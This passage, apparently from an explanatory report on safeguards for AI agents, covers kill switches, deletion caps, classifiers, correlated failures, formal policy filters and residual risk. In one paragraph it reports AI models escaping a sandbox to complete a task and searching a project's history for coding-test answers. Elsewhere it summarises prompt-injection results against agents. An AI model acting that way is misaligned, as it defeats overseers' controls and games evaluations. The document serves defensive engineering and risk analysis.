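| A hosting company is carrying out a large deletion the agent requested | the deletion continues | the deletion may continue, since the company has already accepted the request |
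| A second agent has a copy of the token | the second agent continues | the second agent loses access |

In the third case, neither step is enough, and someone has to cancel the deletion at the hosting company. OpenAI recommends checking afterwards that work the agent delegated has stopped. Short-lived credentials help here, because any token the responders overlook soon expires.

If an agent shares a key with the company's website, cancelling the key to stop the agent also takes down the website, and a tired engineer may hesitate to do that at 02:00. The decision is easier if each agent has its own credentials. OpenAI also advises writing down who responds, how they stop the work and what has to happen before it resumes. Knight's staff had no such instructions. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy.

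### How much happens in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that when the company's most advanced models run research jobs, a central system can halt their output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. This is much faster than in September, when OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one agent, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

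A fast loop can still do a lot of damage in 35 seconds. The Windows script destroyed about 466 live files a second. At that rate, it would have deleted about 16,300 files in 35 seconds, or about a third of the project files that the developer lost. This only illustrates the scale, because the 35 seconds comes from a research cluster at OpenAI and the deletion rate comes from one developer's computer.

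| What ends the deletion | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| A cap of 100 deletions | at most 100 |
| A halt that someone orders immediately | about 16,310 |
| A halt that someone orders after a minute | about 44,270 |
| Nothing | 48,218 |

The cap takes effect after about a fifth of a second, whether or not anyone notices the deletions. The halt takes 35 seconds even if someone orders it at the first deletion, which is unlikely at night.

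The comparison also makes the halt look more effective than it would have been, because halting the model's output would not by itself have stopped the script, which was already running separately. A cap can also fail if it counts the wrong thing. A limit of 100 tool calls would have made no difference to a deletion that probably took only one. The file system, or a program that handles all deletions for the agent, has to count the deletions.

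A cap of 100 would also have blocked the intended job of deleting a mirror of 7,332 files. A cap of 7,332 would have let the job finish if the script had worked properly. But the faulty script deleted live files and mirror files together, and if it mixed them evenly, about 6,360 of the first 7,332 files deleted would have been live. That loss would have been 87% smaller than the actual one, but still serious.

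In this case, delayed deletion would have worked better than any cap. The agent could have renamed the old mirror's folder, built the new mirror beside it and left the old one for the developer to delete a week later. Renaming a folder doesn't affect the files its links point to. The developer would have needed some spare disk space for a week.

### Effects that stay done

Some actions can't be fully undone. Once an agent has shown one customer's medical details to another, nobody can make that person forget them, and the company can't replace the details as it could a leaked password. It can send a correction to a mistaken email, but it can't unsend the original, and the recipient may already have acted on it. A completed payment can be recovered only if the recipient cooperates or the bank can reverse it.

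These actions have to be delayed before they take effect. An outgoing message can wait in a queue for 30 minutes, and a payment can wait until the next working day. The right delay depends on how soon someone will look. Thirty minutes is plenty at 14:00 if a member of staff checks the queue, but it doesn't help at 02:00 when nobody is checking. Because the delay also holds up correct messages, a company might send routine appointment reminders at once and hold anything that offers money or contains personal details until morning.

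Disclosure is the hardest to delay, because even a web search can send a customer's details outside the company. Holding every search for review would make the agent useless for research, so the practical choice is never to give it such data and the search tool at the same time.

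## Why do these measures reduce the risk without removing it?

Narrow credentials, sandboxes, action classifiers, caps and tested backups all make a serious accident less likely or less damaging. Even so, Anthropic tells users that its classifier "does not eliminate risk," which is true of almost any safety measure. Some routes to harm can be closed completely, but there are good arguments that an agent with enough access to do its job still carries some risk of serious harm, and that nobody can bring this risk to zero without making the agent useless.

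### Small misses add up

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent attempts is dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of those, as Anthropic's did in the tester study. In 10,000 actions the agent attempts ten dangerous ones on average, and 1.1 get through. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.11)^10,000 ≈ 67%

An agent that makes 500 tool calls a night reaches 10,000 in 20 nights. The table shows the same chance for other catch rates and numbers of actions.

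| Actions | 89% caught | 99% caught | 99.9% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and the true rate surely varies a lot between jobs, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If a company improves its classifier from 99% to 99.9% and then runs ten times as many agents, its risk is the same as before.

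Misses probably cluster in practice. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of attacks on agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 9.5% of the time. The actual rate is probably lower because some targets withstand repeated attempts while others are weak. If an agent's accidents cluster in the same way, the formula overstates the chance of at least one miss. The average number of misses stays the same, so nights with misses are less frequent but have more misses each.

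A miss also doesn't always cause a loss. If a missed action deletes a folder that someone can restore the next day, 1.1 misses a month may be quite acceptable. The argument is strongest against relying on a classifier as the only protection against irreversible actions.

### The access that makes an agent useful

An agent whose job is to change customer records can change them wrongly. A company can remove the agent's access to everything else, but the agent needs access to those records to do its job.

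In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how closely usefulness and exposure are linked. They tested small language models as agents on office tasks in seven fields, including finance, travel and telecoms, and tried to make them misbehave. They then filtered the agents' tool calls so that the agents could read permitted data but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

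In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks rarely involved changing anything, the agents still completed about 75% of them with the filter in place, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The filter barely reduced the agents' usefulness there, but it removed most of their usefulness on work that needed the access it restricted.

A more selective filter would let the right changes through and block the wrong ones. Some wrong changes are easy to define, such as a refund to somebody else's card. Others take judgment to identify, such as a refund for a complaint that doesn't deserve one, and a filter that always judged those correctly could do the agent's job itself.

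An agent that can't change anything can still do harm through what it writes. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at producing a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the filter and 41.0% without it.

### When safeguards fail together

Companies respond to misses by adding more safeguards, but whatever gets past one may get past the next for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows the appeal of adding safeguards with an example in which ten protections each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times.

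*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, treats shared causes separately. For two safeguards, the calculation is:

chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

Here *c* is the chance that a single cause defeats both safeguards, and *a* and *b* are each safeguard's chance of failing for a separate reason when that cause is absent.

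Suppose a classifier and a human reviewer each miss 100 out of 1,000 dangerous actions. Both miss the same 50 because those actions look harmless to anyone reading the command, which doesn't show who owns the files. Each also misses 50 of the other 950 for its own reasons, and about three of those are the same actions. About 53 actions therefore get past both checks, more than five times the ten expected if their misses were independent. A third check with the same blind spot would only reduce the 53 to about 50.

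Decades ago, Knight and Leveson, two researchers with no connection to the trading firm, tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same with code from twelve AI models. Combining five of these programs by majority vote still improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

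Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

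Copies of a single model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents using the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

These experiments used forecasts and test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about checks on an agent's actions. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a "key unanswered question" whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to give real assurance.

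Agreement also doesn't prove that two models share a flaw. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that both may find the same questions hard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. The remedy depends on the cause. Buying the second checker from another company may help if the first has a flaw particular to it. If the case is hard because nobody stated whose files the agent could delete, another model will probably miss it too, and the user needs to supply the rule.

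Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A classifier evaluates commands by their meaning, a deletion cap only counts files, and a backup in another account protects the data whatever the command was. They can still share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that lets the agent raise the cap and delete the backup. PocketOS's usable backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, so one request deleted both the data and those backups.

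### Safer tools and wider access

As agents become more reliable, people give them more to do. Anthropic says that by 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, something it would have refused outright a year earlier. It says this access has made its developers more productive. The company believes that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do has kept growing.

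Safeguards can also lead developers to supervise agents less. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving its actions. The container limits the damage the agent can do. Giving up supervision in return may well be a good trade, but the container then reduces the risk by less than it would if the developer kept watching.

More capable models can also cause new problems. Anthropic says they make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to finish a task, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

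This argument is the least certain to hold, because companies decide how much access to give their agents. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from release because it judged the possible damage too great. Still, companies are under pressure to widen access, because restricting an agent that could safely do more costs its owner money.

### Many agents with the same flaw

Limiting each agent still allows a large combined loss if many agents fail at once. Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 refund agents, each with a cap of $1,000 a night, and each has a 1% chance on any night of malfunctioning and spending its whole cap. If the agents fail independently, about ten do so each night, and the retailer loses around $10,000. If they all run on the same model and fail together on 1% of nights, the average loss is still $10,000 a night, but the retailer loses nothing on most nights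 and $1 million on three or four nights a year.

The retailer can fix this with a cap on total refunds. But if the 1,000 agents belong to 1,000 different shops, no shop can see the total, let alone limit it. Reid and colleagues' central argument is that agents from different organisations can interact to cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Agents can also pass errors to one another. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents act within their permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend a form with required fields, so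 that a missing departure airport stops the booking.

Later agents don't reliably catch such errors. In a study the report cites, one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier mistakes.

### Could this reach critical services?

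The faulty model update that Stein warns about could, in principle, hit financial systems or critical infrastructure. Agents could also all withdraw money from the same bank at once, or overwhelm an emergency phone line designed for people.

There is little evidence that any of this will happen. Stein writes that such risks "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised." Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping, at scale, the online systems they depend on. The accidents on record are severe but local. PocketOS and its customers had a weekend of serious disruption, and Stein mentions agents' mistakes that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. None of these accidents spread from one company's agents to another's and brought down an essential service.

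Faulty software nearly ruined Knight Capital in 45 minutes without any AI, but it did not ruin the market. A catastrophe caused by honest error would probably require many agents with access to essential systems, a mistake they all made at about the same time, and no independent limit that stopped it. Each of these conditions is plausible on its own. No such catastrophe has happened yet, but that is only mildly reassuring because agents have had wide access for such a short time.

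### Routes that a boundary closes completely

A hard boundary closes some routes to harm completely. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it from there. Anthropic points out that this holds whether the danger comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. It also holds however many actions the agent takes, whereas a classifier's misses add up over 10,000 actions.

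The boundary blocks only that route. An agent without the payment key can still ask a broker to make a wrong payment, and the leak through an approved site showed that data can leave a sandbox that is working as designed.

A boundary also fails differently from a classifier, which misses a fraction of cases from the first day. A boundary typically stops everything it covers until someone finds a flaw or changes a setting, and then it may stop nothing. That possibility is a good reason to test the boundary, but it doesn't make the boundary equivalent to a classifier that catches 89% of cases.

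### What a proof covers and what it costs

Some researchers go further and prove mathematically that their software enforces its rules. Sankar and colleagues did this for their filter, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. When an agent requests a tool call, the filter looks up the relevant facts, such as who owns an order, in the company's own records rather than relying on the agent's claims. It then allows the call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds and no rule forbids it. If a fact is missing, it blocks the call.

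The proof guarantees that the filter never allows a call that breaks the written policy, but only if the records are accurate and every important call goes through the filter. It can't rule out mistakes in the policy itself.

The test of the filter used simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, with 45 rules covering 43 tools. Without the filter, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations; with it, they carried out none. When the filter told agents which rule they had broken, the share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance. When it refused without explanation, the share fell to 68.9%, which is probably a real loss.

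That is a very good result, and many companies would gladly give up about two tasks in every hundred to remove a whole class of error. But when another model checked the conversations against the full policy, it still flagged 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%. Some of those flags were mistakes, while others concerned requirements that the researchers hadn't turned into formal rules.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, make the strongest case for enforcing fixed rules in software. They reviewed the safety requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 (74%). Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a customer had already taken the flight they wanted to cancel. When the same rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least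 one in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in software didn't reduce the number of tasks completed and sometimes raised it, perhaps because agents tried a permitted alternative after a refusal.

The other 26% of the rules were hard to enforce with software. One told the airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and software can't easily decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest allowing compensation only when the customer types the word "compensation". A program can enforce this, but it would refuse a customer who asks for money back without using that word. They also chose agents with a narrow job and few tools, and acknowledge that writing such rules for a general-purpose agent is far harder.

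Agents with proven limits on where data can go tend to complete fewer tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent on software that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and carries the label through every step. They proved that secret data can't influence public output, and the proof covers programs the model writes as it goes. On a set of simulated banking tasks with GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL, an earlier design with similar aims, completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

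Part of the new agent's advantage comes from a deliberate exception that lets it mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable when the task requires it, such as an invoice the user has asked it to pay. Without this exception, the agent completed fewer tasks with both models tested this way. With it, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. A proof can establish where the payment details came from, but not that the bill is genuine.

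Protection reduces performance even more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan, with alternative branches, before the agent saw any web page, so nothing on a page could add a new action to the plan. With leading models, the design kept at most 57% of normal performance. A fake cookie notice could still trick the agent into choosing the wrong branch.

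*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes the general limit, which is that a "certified" agent meets fixed criteria under stated assumptions but isn't guaranteed to act safely in every sense.

### Compared with the person it replaces

People also delete the wrong database. The Railway customer who lost a production volume in April may well have deleted it by hand, and Knight's losses began when a technician missed a server. If a company would otherwise give the job to a tired engineer, it should compare the agent with that engineer rather than expect it to make no mistakes.

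Suppose an engineer makes a harmful error in one task in 2,000, and an agent with good safeguards makes one in 5,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the engineer would make about five errors and the agent about two. The agent is the safer choice unless its errors do more than 2.5 times as much harm on average. They might do that much harm if the engineer would have noticed a mistake within minutes and the agent's mistake continues until morning. A hundred copies of one agent are also more likely than a hundred engineers to make the same mistake on the same night.

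Figures comparing how often people and agents issue bad commands are hard to find. The tester study offers little evidence on this because it compared people with a classifier as reviewers of commands.

The comparison is a good argument against rejecting agents just because some risk remains. But the risk does remain, so a company that replaces an engineer with a safer agent still needs backups.

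### If models improve faster than access grows

Better models might reduce the total harm even as people use them more. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline runs that broke a safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, but the drop from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's weakened sandbox is more recent and proportionally much larger.

In the earlier example, a company's monthly losses rose tenfold after it switched to a model with a tenth of the error rate. If the number of tasks had grown only fivefold and the cost of an accident had stayed the same, losses would have halved. If that pattern held for several generations of models, accidents could become rare enough that few companies worried about them.

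More capable models might remove the remaining risk, but it isn't safe to assume they will. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* cites a study of 18 months of model releases in which accuracy improved but consistency and predictability improved only modestly. Greater ability can also make a model easier to misuse. When Sankar and colleagues tested four smaller models without the filter, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest and 74.4% against the largest. However, the rate was only 40.3% against a bigger, newer model.

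### What stays open for a refund agent

Suppose the company running the customer-service agent from the earlier sections has followed most of the advice so far. The agent works in a sandbox, a broker makes its payments, and the payment service enforces the limits.

| What could go wrong | What the company has set up | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks the payment key | the broker holds the key outside the sandbox | nothing, unless the broker fails |
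| The agent deletes the order database | no credential for it and no network route to it | nothing, unless the boundary fails |
| The agent sends a $400 refund by mistake | the payment service refuses anything above $50 | the agent could send ten refunds of $40 instead |
| The agent misreads the policy and sends wrong $40 refunds | a total cap of $1,000 a night | up to 25 wrong refunds a night |
| The agent tells one customer about another's order | replies with personal details wait until morning | disclosure in any reply that the check or the reviewer misses |

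The accidents in the first two rows can't happen while the boundaries work, no matter how badly the agent behaves or how long it runs, so these measures close some routes.

The total risk doesn't reach zero because of the last two rows. The agent's job is to send refunds and answer customers, so the company could rule out wrong refunds and careless replies only by stopping both tasks. It can cap refund losses at $1,000 a night, but it can't set a similar limit on the harm from a reply that reaches the wrong customer.
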